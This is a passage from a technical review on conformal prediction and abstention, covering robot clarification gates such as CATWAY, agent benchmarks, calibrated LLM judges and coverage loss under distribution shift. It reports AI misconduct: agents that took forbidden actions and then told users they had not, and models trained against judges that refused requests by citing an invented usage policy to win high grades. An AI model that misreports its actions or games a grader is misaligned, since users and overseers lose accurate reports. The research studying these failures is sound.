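Here p is the probability of the most probable wrong action and d is the current cut-off. The second penalty applies only to sets that contain the right action, so the model learns to push wrong actions out of those sets. The training recalculates the cut-off at regular intervals because the model's probabilities keep changing. In a simulated grid world, a model trained this way asked for help less often than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or an earlier conformal training method.

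Asking fewer questions is an improvement only if the robot still succeeds. *AmbiK* (2025), a set of ambiguous kitchen tasks, compares KnowNo with two later methods, LAP and LofreeCP, on KnowNo's own data with a target of 80%. KnowNo asked for help in 85% of cases and succeeded in 79%. LAP asked in 31% and succeeded in 17%, while LofreeCP asked in 27% and succeeded in 14%.

### Asking about the goal itself

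All these planners ask which action to take next. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot instead asks about the goal it is learning. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations fit both a goal that ignores the laptop and one that includes it, so the robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person just was not paying attention to it.

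The robot measures how much each feature, such as the distance to the laptop, varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in simulations where an agent either optimised or ignored that feature. It then names the feature that the person seems to have neglected and requests new demonstrations that take it into account.

Merker and colleagues tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the goal it learned by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The learned goal got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without an explanation, and by 0.016 when it first acted out what it had learned so far. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the experiment tested the value of the question but not the detection method, which they tested in simulations.

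This approach has no conformal guarantee, and the robot can ask only about features on its list. If the list leaves out the laptop, the robot cannot discover that the laptop matters.

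## CATWAY, a robot gate that weighs the cost of acting, asking and refusing

KnowNo asks a person whenever its prediction set contains more than one option, whether the user might want either of two sodas or the instruction might be dangerous. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a prediction set does not show how credible each of its members is, so the set alone does not determine how to act. An agent can still choose sensibly if it knows how bad each mistake would be.

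### The worst-case rule

*CATWAY*, a November 2026 paper by Erik Derner, describes a gate that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. An instruction can be in one of four conditions. It is clear if the robot can carry it out safely and it has one reasonable reading. It is ambiguous if several readings lead to different actions, as when someone says "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a workshop with three types of bolt. It is infeasible if the robot lacks a necessary object, location or ability, and unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority. Each combination of action and condition has a loss:

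| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers reflect one operator's preferences, and another operator could choose different ones. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a cost of 2 because a person who insists might get the robot to carry it out.

Suppose someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" and the prediction set is {clear, ambiguous}. The worst loss over the set is 5 for executing, 1 for asking and 4 for refusing. A robot that guards against the worst case should therefore ask. In general, this rule picks

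the action a with the smallest value of max ℓ(a, y) over all labels y in C(x)

where ℓ(a, y) is the loss from the table.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that this is the best rule for an agent that knows only the set and its coverage guarantee, and that wants a particular kind of limit on its loss. The limit must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, for an error level ε below 50%, and be as low as possible on average. The worst loss over the set is such a limit, because the loss can exceed it only when the set omits the right label. If the agent chose another action, it could never rule out that the right label is the one that makes that action worst.

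Prediction sets can keep all the information this kind of agent needs. Kiyani and colleagues also proved that even if the agent knew all the true probabilities, its best policy would be the same as applying the worst-case rule to suitably designed sets. They give an algorithm that builds such sets from a model's estimated probabilities and the table of losses. Its guarantee requires exchangeability, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

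### When the set leaves out the dangerous label

The worst-case rule does not account for the loss when the correct label is missing from the set. If the set is {clear}, the rule always executes, because executing a clear instruction has zero loss. But if the instruction is actually unsafe, executing it has a loss of 20.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, extended the analysis to agents that care about their average loss. For each action, let L_in be the largest loss over labels inside the set and L_out the largest over labels outside it. If the set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − ε, the highest possible average loss is

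L_in + ε × max(0, L_out − L_in)

The agent should choose the action that makes this smallest. With the losses above and ε = 0.15, the values for the singleton {clear} are

- execute: 0 + 0.15 × (20 − 0) = 3
- ask: 1 + 0.15 × (2 − 1) = 1.15
- refuse: 4, since no loss outside the set is larger

So the robot should ask even though only one label is left. Executing is no better for any other set, so the robot would never act at this error level. At ε = 0.05, executing has a value of 1.00 and asking 1.05, and the robot would execute because the lower value is better. It switches to asking when the error level rises above 1/19, or about 5.3%. An operator who wants a robot to act when one label is left therefore has to consider the worst possible mistake when choosing the error level.

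The formula is pessimistic because it assumes every miss is the most harmful possible. It also assumes the set has the promised coverage at each individual input, which generally can't be guaranteed. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to sets with ordinary average coverage and rely on experiments to justify this. In tests that included medical diagnosis, their method made fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule, especially when mistakes outside the set were harmful.

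### Expected loss

CATWAY uses probabilities instead of a set. Suppose the gate gives "put the bowl in the microwave" a 0.9 probability of being clear and 0.1 of being ambiguous. The expected losses are

- execute: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5
- ask: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- refuse: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9

The robot executes, whereas under the worst-case rule it would ask. If the remaining 0.1 were on "unsafe" instead, the expected loss would be 2 for executing and 1.1 for asking, so the robot would ask.

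This extends Chow's comparison of answering and abstaining to three actions and four conditions. With this table of losses, the gate executes when

p(clear) > 5 × p(ambiguous) + 2 × p(infeasible) + 18 × p(unsafe)

and refuses when

4 × p(infeasible) + 5 × p(unsafe) > 3

In all other cases, the robot asks. If the only doubt is between clear and ambiguous, it executes when the probability of "clear" is above 5/6 and never refuses. If the doubt is between clear and unsafe, it executes only when that probability is above 18/19. An operator who changes the losses gets new thresholds without refitting the probabilities.

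The expected-loss rule minimizes average loss if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that instructions given a 0.9 probability of being clear are clear 90% of the time. If 30% of those instructions were ambiguous, the average loss would be 1.5 for executing and 0.7 for asking. The worst-case rule would still ask, as long as the set contained both labels. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on how much the operator trusts the probabilities.

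For each decision, Derner estimates the four probabilities from eleven language model answers. In ten of them, the model classifies the instruction, which gives a vote. In the other, it rates the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk on scales from 0 to 1. A logistic regression then turns the vote and the three ratings into the probabilities.

### From the household to other robots

Derner fitted the gate on 432 labelled household instructions and then froze it. The test sets were 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for two new kinds of robot (an arm in a production cell and a robot that delivered items around a research building), and 198 instructions from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation set by other authors. The experiments used three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step, for a total of six configurations.

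One of the comparison methods was a conformal set rule with ε = 0.15, calibrated on the same household instructions. It builds a set from the ten votes. If the set is a singleton, the robot takes the right action for that label. If the set contains only "infeasible" and "unsafe", it refuses, and otherwise it asks. For every non-empty set, this is also what the worst-case rule recommends with the losses above, so the experiment in effect compares the two rules. Here is the mean loss per instruction, averaged over the six configurations:

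| | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal set rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt that only asks what to do | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY had a clear advantage over the conformal rule only on household instructions, and even there the difference was statistically significant in just two configurations, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 without reasoning. On other instructions, the two methods did not differ significantly.

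The household advantage required both the expected-loss rule and the better probabilities. Household loss was 0.381 when Derner applied a similar set rule to CATWAY's probabilities, and 0.372 with the expected-loss rule applied to the vote alone. The comparison also favours the expected-loss rule, because that rule is designed to minimise mean loss.

Neither method executed any of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any configuration. CATWAY also executed none after a scripted person replied "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." With 95% confidence, the true rate of unsafe execution in each configuration is at most about 2.1%. The test covered only written decisions, which no robot carried out, and TRUST-NAV contains no unsafe instructions.

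The results show that both gates can work well in settings where nobody calibrated them, but without a guarantee. The conformal rule's guarantee of 85% set coverage does not hold in a production cell, because instructions there are not exchangeable with household instructions. CATWAY has no such guarantee, and its probabilities were accurate in the new settings only to the extent that the model's votes and ratings meant the same thing there as in the household.

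The instructions for the new robots were also easier, with the models' votes identifying the right condition for 93–99% of them, compared with 82–95% of the household instructions. Neither method would have limited the losses if the shift had been towards instructions that the models confidently misjudged. The results could support a claim about similar instructions for these robots, but a hospital robot would need its own test.

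### Ten votes from one model

A gate based only on the vote failed in two of the six configurations. The vote was usually unanimous, on 74–98% of the calibration instructions depending on the configuration. A unanimous vote cannot mean certainty, so the gate has to reserve some probability for the conditions that received no votes. It does this by adding a small number ν to each count. If all ten votes are for "clear", the probabilities are

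p(clear) = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν), and ν / (10 + 4ν) for each other condition

Putting these into the rule for executing gives 10 + ν > 25ν, or ν < 5/12. So if ν is below about 0.417, the robot executes every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote, and if ν is above that, it asks about every one of them.

Gemma 4 without reasoning had a fitted value of 0.447, which gives each condition without votes a probability of 3.8%. One of these conditions is "unsafe", which has a loss of 20 and accounts for most of the expected loss from executing. That expected loss is 1.06, compared with 1.00 for asking, so the robot did not execute any clear instructions in any test set. Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, with a fitted value of 0.562, had the same problem.

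This caution was reasonable on household instructions, because 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. But all 42 of its unanimous "clear" votes for the new robots were right, and the robot still asked a needless question each time. The vote-only gate had a mean loss of 0.490 on TRUST-NAV in both failing configurations, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for CATWAY. A slightly lower fitted value, 0.398, would have reduced Gemma's loss on TRUST-NAV to 0.106.

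Agreement among ten samples from one model doesn't provide a guarantee like the question parser's, because the model can make the same mistake ten times. The reliability of a unanimous vote has to be learned from labelled examples and can vary by domain. CATWAY's ratings help because they can differ between two instructions that both received ten "clear" votes. In the new domains, CATWAY executed 89–100% of the instructions with unanimous "clear" votes. The conformal rule also avoided the problem outside the household, because it executes whenever "clear" is the only label in the set.

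### Agents without a gate

A separate gate would be unnecessary if language models already held back at the right times. The mean losses for the two prompts suggest that the small models in Derner's test did not. Stating the losses in the prompt helped, and outside the household the models' decisions were then not significantly worse than CATWAY's for four of the six configurations. But the models given this prompt executed five unsafe instructions across all the tests.

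Larger models have the same difficulty in longer tasks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, all from spring 2026 or earlier, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent can carry out one task in each pair. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random whether to act cannot score above 25% on average.

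The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. On pairs that tested ambiguous actions, scores ranged from 19% to 53%.

The agent often had the information it needed to hold back. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to hold back came after a tool had returned the warning sign. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then reported that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the forbidden action and then told the user that it hadn't.

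The the seriousness of a possible mistake also seemed to have little effect on the models' decisions. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only required a report. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found something similar in agents given incomplete instructions for managing computer systems. They asked more often when the instruction did not say which item to change, but not when the potential damage was greater. How often they asked also depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku asked in 38–45% of runs, depending on the software around it, and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

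### Recognising a problem and acting on it

Models can often identify ambiguous questions when asked to, but they rarely ask for clarification when answering them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because *Annie* has been filmed several times. When asked to judge whether the questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time and asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when given relevant passages.

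This is weak evidence about agents in late 2026, because the models were old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and guessing at a trivia question does little harm. But *DelegationBench* (October 2026) reports the same gap for decisions about actions. Every model it tested stopped to ask the user less often when it was acting than when it was judging whether an action should go ahead.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested agents on questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The agents could give a forecast, search the web or say that the outcome was unpredictable. Twelve models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% when they also saw a panel of market indicators.

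In a second experiment, on cryptocurrency prices, a false panel had about the same effect as a real one. The models gave forecasts in 37.6% of cases with a real panel, 36.8% with one whose figures were all wrong for that date, and 24.5% with a shorter panel. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, while four models never gave a forecast and three almost always did.

Aggarwal uses "commit" for giving any forecast, which makes the result sound more alarming than it is. Most of the forecasts were close to 50%. If only those at least 15 points from 50% counted, the commitment rate with the full panel of share indicators would be 7.5% instead of 54.0%. The experiment still shows that irrelevant evidence can change whether an agent declines. A detailed description of the scene could have a similar effect on a robot without making the instruction any clearer.

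The effect largely disappeared when the prompt told the models to decide whether the question was knowable before choosing an action. Forecasts fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, compared with 47.6% under an instruction of similar length to be thorough. CATWAY separates the two steps completely, since the language model only assesses the instruction and a fixed rule chooses the action.

Another option is to train the model to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method uses two rewards. One depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the right answer, so a vague question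 scores low on this reward even when asking was right.

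## Language-model judges that defer on uncertain human preferences

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, because asking people about millions of pairs costs too much. A judge that declines the pairs it is unsure about is a selective classifier that predicts human preferences. A guarantee for such a judge comes closer to a claim about what people want, but it covers only recorded preferences.

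### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, aimed for a guarantee of the form

P(judge's choice = human choice | judge answers) ≥ 1 − α

which should hold for at least a share 1 − δ of possible calibration sets. If several people labelled a pair, the "human choice" is the majority vote.

GPT-4's own probabilities were a poor confidence score for the judge. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chat assistants, they differed from its actual accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead had the model imitate up to five annotators. For each one, the prompt includes a few example preferences, and the model predicts that annotator's verdict on the new pair. The confidence score is the average of the predicted probabilities. If three simulated annotators give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the judge picks A with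 a confidence of 0.7.

This reduced the gap on AlpacaEval to about 10 points, but imitating people may not be the main reason, because the gap was 11 points even when the example preferences were random. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, the gap fell from 20 points to 8 with random preferences and to 4 with real ones.

The method sets the confidence threshold by applying fixed-sequence testing to the same binomial bound as for image classifiers. It starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it until the bound exceeds α.

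When a judge declines a pair, the pair goes to a stronger and more expensive judge, and if the last judge also declines, the system gives no verdict. With three judges, the method gives each threshold a failure probability of δ/3 and calibrates the threshold on the pairs that the earlier judges declined. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it stays below α if each judge's rate does.

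Jung and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' choices between two chatbots' answers. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people on about 78% of them. The three-judge system met a target of 80% agreement while judging 79.1% of the pairs, and the cheaper Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 handled 88.1% of those. With a target of 85%, it judged 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. These models are long out of date, but later methods build on the same approach.

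### SCOPE

Language-model judges often favour whichever answer they see first. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) deal with this by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities it gives each answer. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65. The closer the average is to 0.5, the more uncertain the verdict.

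SCOPE then picks the loosest threshold at which

(errors + 1) / (pairs judged) ≤ α

on the calibration set. At α = 0.1, a threshold that lets through 200 pairs may include up to 19 errors. The binomial bound in Trust or Escalate would allow only 14 at 90% confidence, so SCOPE can usually judge more pairs.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, since its theorem limits only the error rate averaged over calibration sets. The proof also seems to have a gap, because it swaps the new pair with a calibration pair without recomputing the threshold, which depends on the calibration pairs. The rule comes from Linear Expectation Constraints, the method that Wang, Ye and colleagues later repaired because it could slightly exceed its target.

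The measured error rates were nevertheless close to the target. Badshah and colleagues used 2,000 pairs from each of three collections, leaving out ties, and averaged over 1,000 splits. With a 10% target, the error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three collections. Here are the results for the smallest and largest judges:

| | Qwen2.5-7B: error when judging everything | Qwen2.5-7B: answer rate with SCOPE | Llama-3.1-70B: error when judging everything | Llama-3.1-70B: answer rate with SCOPE |
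|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% | 13.4% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 58.3% |

Even when the average error rate is near the target, many individual splits can exceed it. Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically as a judge, had an average error rate of 9.8% on Chatbot Arena with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so it probably exceeded the 10% target in nearly half of the splits. A user who calibrates only once may prefer the stronger guarantee of Trust or Escalate, even though it means fewer verdicts.

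### Choosing among ten answers

Systems often generate many answers and keep the best one. With more answers, the judge spreads its probability more thinly, and high confidence becomes a less reliable sign of agreement with people. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often raising the confidence threshold lowered agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of threshold comparisons when there were five answers and 34% when there were twenty.

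The method first uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist. For each calibration example, it records where the judge ranked the answer people preferred. If the conformal threshold is a rank of 3, the shortlist for every new question is the judge's top three answers. The judge then picks the top answer if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise abstains.

Suppose the shortlist contains the preferred answer at least 90% of the time. Suppose also that when the judge answers from a shortlist containing the preferred answer, it picks that answer at least 90% of the time. The judge's answers are then guaranteed to match the preferred answer at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, provided the shortlist is no more likely to miss the preferred answer when the judge has a large lead. This assumption held in the reported tests. For GPT-OSS-120B on TL;DR, the shortlist missed the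 preferred answer 7.1% of the time overall and 0.3% of the time when the lead was at least 0.8.

With ten answers per question, GPT-OSS-120B always answering agreed with the human label on 54–60% of questions across four data sets. The two-stage method answered 64–72% of questions and agreed with the human label on 88–90% of those. Li and colleagues report that it met the 81% target in 95–97% of splits. Using the same score without the shortlist, the model answered 50–58% of questions and met the target in 72–79% of splits.

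Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. On TL;DR, agreement without the shortlist averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. At most about 16% of splits could then fall below 81%, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the reported success rate implies that 24% did. The shortlist may therefore improve reliability by less than the success rates suggest.

People had only chosen between two answers at a time, so Li and colleagues treated the answer preferred most often as the best of the ten. Where there were too few answers, they added some written by other language models, but no one had compared these added answers with the rest.

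### What a recorded preference leaves out

Suppose that for every pair, 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, and that a judge always picks the answer the 60% prefer. Its measured agreement with humans depends on how many people label each pair:

| People asked about each pair | Judge's agreement with the majority label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 101 | 98% |

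With 101 people per pair, the judge would easily pass a test requiring 90% agreement, even though 40% of people would disagree with each verdict. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar effect in real data. Replacing three people's individual labels with their majority vote raised agreement between models and people by an average of 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

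The 80% result on Chatbot Arena has the opposite problem, because that data set has only one vote per pair. To see how contested the pairs were, Jung and colleagues collected three to five new votes on each of 600 pairs. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the system judged, compared with 82% on pairs it declined. The system therefore seems to decline contested pairs more often. However, small groups make opinion look more united than it is. If the population is split 60 to 40 and three people are chosen at random, on average 76% of the three will be in their group's majority.

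The system also accepted some pairs on which annotators disagreed. In one, Mistral-7B chose between two summaries of a post by an 18-year-old looking for a first credit card. Only 60% of the annotators preferred the summary it picked, but its choice counted as fully correct.

Such splits are common, and most are not mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found them in about 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref collection and 24% in HelpSteer2. People often disagreed about how long or detailed an answer should be. About a fifth of the disagreements involved a request with more than one reasonable reading. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt. With a majority label, one reading counts as correct for everyone, whereas a robot following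 the unanimity rule would ask the user which one they meant.

The label also depends on which people the researchers hire. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on 2,885 MultiPref pairs where each group agreed internally. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. A judge that disagreed with the crowdworkers on 10% of such pairs could therefore disagree with the experts on as many as 19%. All three language-model judges that Jha tested agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

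Random labelling errors mostly make a calibrated judge more cautious. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, Llama-3.1-70B's answer rate on Chatbot Arena fell from 58% to 6%, while its error rate against the correct labels fell to 2%. Calibration does not correct for a bias that the judge shares with the annotators. If both prefer longer answers even when a shorter one is more useful, calibration counts their matching verdicts as correct. Length is then a proxy goal, and more labels from the same annotators would not reveal it.

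### When verdicts select or train answers

The guarantees apply to pairs like those in the calibration set, and the effect of using different pairs varies. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and their system still met its target in more than 90% of splits. But when Badshah and colleagues calibrated on RewardBench and tested on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, the error rate was 15–20% instead of the guaranteed 10%.

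Using the judge's verdicts to choose answers creates its own distribution shift, because selection favours answers that the judge overrates. Suppose that one answer in 100 contains a trick, such as an invented source, that makes the judge confidently prefer it to any ordinary answer. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the judge could easily pass a test that allows a 10% error rate. But if a system generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one the same judge ranks highest, it will keep an answer with the trick for 63% of questions, since that is how often at least one of the 100 contains it.

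Training a model against a judge makes answers that fool the judge more common. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models to score well with small judges and then had a stronger language model grade the results. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the training score kept rising while the stronger model's grades began to fall. Models trained with judges that did reason first got high grades from the stronger model too, but partly because they had learned to deceive it. They refused the request, cited an invented usage policy that banned it, and then declared the refusal appropriate.

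These judges did not abstain, and the final grader was a model rather than a person, so the experiment does not directly test a calibrated judge. Abstaining would help only if the deceptive answers made the judge less confident. A developer could check this by having people label new pairs of answers from the trained model and recalibrating the judge, but further training would change the answers again.

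Training on a judge's verdicts could also teach a model to guess when it should ask a question. Zhang and colleagues found that language-model judges tend to name a clear winner even when people are split, and sometimes penalise a chatbot for asking what an ambiguous request means.

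## Conformal classifiers before and during COVID-19

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) uses the pandemic to test conformal prediction under changing conditions. It covers eight prediction tasks from a supply chain data set called SALT. Each task is to fill in one detail of an order, such as its payment terms or the plant that will supply it. The classifiers use LightGBM, a standard method that builds decision trees one after another, and were trained on orders placed before February 2020. Lee set the conformal threshold for a 90% target using the first half of the records from February to July 2020, and used the second half as a check. All the test orders date from after July 2020. The calibration data come from the start of the pandemic, so only the training data are entirely from before it.

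Here is the average set coverage over 50 training runs with different random seeds:

| Task | Possible labels | February–July 2020 | After July 2020 | Top feature's share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54.2% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 48.8% |
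| Delivery terms (per item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 28.9% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms (per order) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 42.6% |

The smallest calibration set had 35,737 examples, so bad luck in calibration cannot explain the losses. The passage of time alone does not seem to explain them either, because no task lost more than 2 percentage points when Lee repeated the exercise using only data from 2018 and 2019.

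### Reliance on one feature

Lee attributes the differences between tasks to how heavily each classifier relied on a single feature, as shown in the last column. The four tasks that lost the most coverage were also the four where the top feature's share was highest. Standard tests for distribution shift found a clear change in all eight tasks, but their results barely predicted which classifiers would fail. Their rank correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19, compared with 0.83 for the top feature's share.

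For the shipping conditions and sales group tasks, the top feature was the order's document number. Only about 2% of these numbers appeared in both the training and the test data. A decision tree sends an unfamiliar number down one of its existing branches and can still give a confident answer. In the three worst tasks, the classifiers became more confident after July 2020, so a user who watched only for rising uncertainty would have been reassured.

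The explanation has exceptions. The sales office classifier relied heavily on one feature and lost almost nothing. Lee suggests that it was protected by a stable second feature, the sales organisation, with 61% of its values common to both periods. But according to another table in the paper, this feature's distributions in the two periods did not overlap at all. The pattern also depends on the type of model. CatBoost, a similar tree method, put 54% of the importance on one feature when predicting shipping conditions and lost only 1.1 points. A small neural network spread its reliance more evenly when predicting the sales group and lost 78 points. Heavy reliance on one feature is therefore a useful warning for some models, but its absence does not make a model safe.

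Some of the lost coverage may have come from empty sets, although Lee describes the failed classifiers as confidently wrong. The conformal score in this study adds up the model's probabilities from its top label down to the right one. That sum is high when the right label ranks low or when the model gives it nearly all the probability. With a threshold of 0.95, a right label with a probability of 0.98 would be excluded, and so would every other label, leaving the set empty.

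Some prediction sets for shipping conditions were probably empty, because accuracy rose by 11.9 points as coverage collapsed to 21.8%. If every set had contained at least the top label, accuracy could not have exceeded coverage, so it would have been at most 21.8% after the rise and below about 10% before it. Empty sets matter because an agent that acts only on singletons would ask when it got one.

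### When the mix of inputs changes

Coverage can fall even if nothing changes within any group of inputs. Suppose that 80% of the calibration examples belong to group A, where the sets contain the right label 95% of the time, and 20% belong to group B, where they contain it 70% of the time. Set coverage is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

If the shares of the two groups swap, it becomes

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%

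The model and threshold have not changed, so any given input still gets the same set. The user gets no warning if coverage falls, because measuring it requires the correct labels.

A selective classifier can get worse in the same way. Suppose it answers 75% of the inputs in group A and gets 2% of those answers wrong, while in group B it answers 50% and gets 20% of those wrong. Out of 1,000 inputs in the original mix, it answers 700 and makes 32 errors, a selective risk of 4.6%. After the swap, it answers 550 and makes 83 errors, a selective risk of 15.1%. Without labels, the user could notice that the answer rate had dropped from 70% to 55%, but not that the selective risk had more than tripled.

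### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

d = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

Let P describe the calibration conditions and Q the conditions of use. Once the threshold is fixed, "the set contains the right label" is an event like any other. Its probability can therefore differ between P and Q by at most d, so

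coverage under Q ≥ coverage under P − d

In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof that the bound also holds for coverage averaged over calibration sets. They add that estimating d from samples is usually impractical.

In the two-group example, d is 0.6 because group A's share falls from 80% to 20%. Under the bound, coverage could drop from 90% to as low as 30%. Coverage actually drops by only 15 points, because the two groups' coverage differs by 25 points and 0.6 × 25 = 15.

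The same reasoning gives a weaker limit for selective risk. In the worst case, a share d of all inputs changes from right answers to wrong ones, which raises selective risk by d/a if the answer rate is a. For a robot that acts alone on 40% of instructions, a distance of 0.04 could lower set coverage by at most 4 percentage points but raise the error rate when it acts alone by up to 10 points.

Coverage depends on the data only through the conformal scores, so it is enough to compare the distributions of scores before and after the shift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that this can give a much smaller distance, especially if the shift affects features that the model ignores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference in the share of scores below any single threshold, is smaller still. *On a Probability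 Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the total variation bound is useless but this distance supports a 90% guarantee for large samples.

Even this smaller distance predicts the actual loss of coverage poorly. For the sales office task, Lee measured a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.994 in one training run, close to the maximum of 1. Average coverage still fell by only 0.1 points, because few scores had crossed the threshold, though nearly all had moved.

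Barber and colleagues also use the bound to improve the method. They give each calibration example i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with example i and the new input swapped. Suppose that dᵢ is 0.3 for 500 old examples and zero for 500 recent ones. With equal weights, the loss could be about 15 points. If the old examples get a weight of 0.1 and the recent ones keep a weight of 1, the limit falls to 2.7 points. On Australian electricity data, where ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, a weighted version stayed close to it. This approach needs recent labelled examples and a good guess about which examples are still relevant.

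### Covariate, label and concept shift

Which repair is possible depends on which part of the relationship between inputs and labels has changed:

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example for the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | How likely each label is for a given input | More requests come from kitchens with two bowls |
| Label shift | How common each label is | What the inputs for each label look like | Users want the metal bowl more often but describe it as before |
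| Concept shift | The rule linking inputs to labels | Possibly the inputs themselves | "The usual bowl" used to mean the plastic one and now means the metal one |

The two-group example is a covariate shift if the group is part of the input. Lee found covariate shift in all eight supply chain tasks and classified four as also having concept shift. However, this classification relied partly on changes in label frequencies, which can also result from covariate shift or label shift. It is therefore unclear from the data how much the rule itself changed during the pandemic.

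### Reweighting the calibration examples

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a repair for covariate shift that weights each calibration score by a likelihood ratio:

w(x) = (probability of input x in use) / (probability of input x in calibration)

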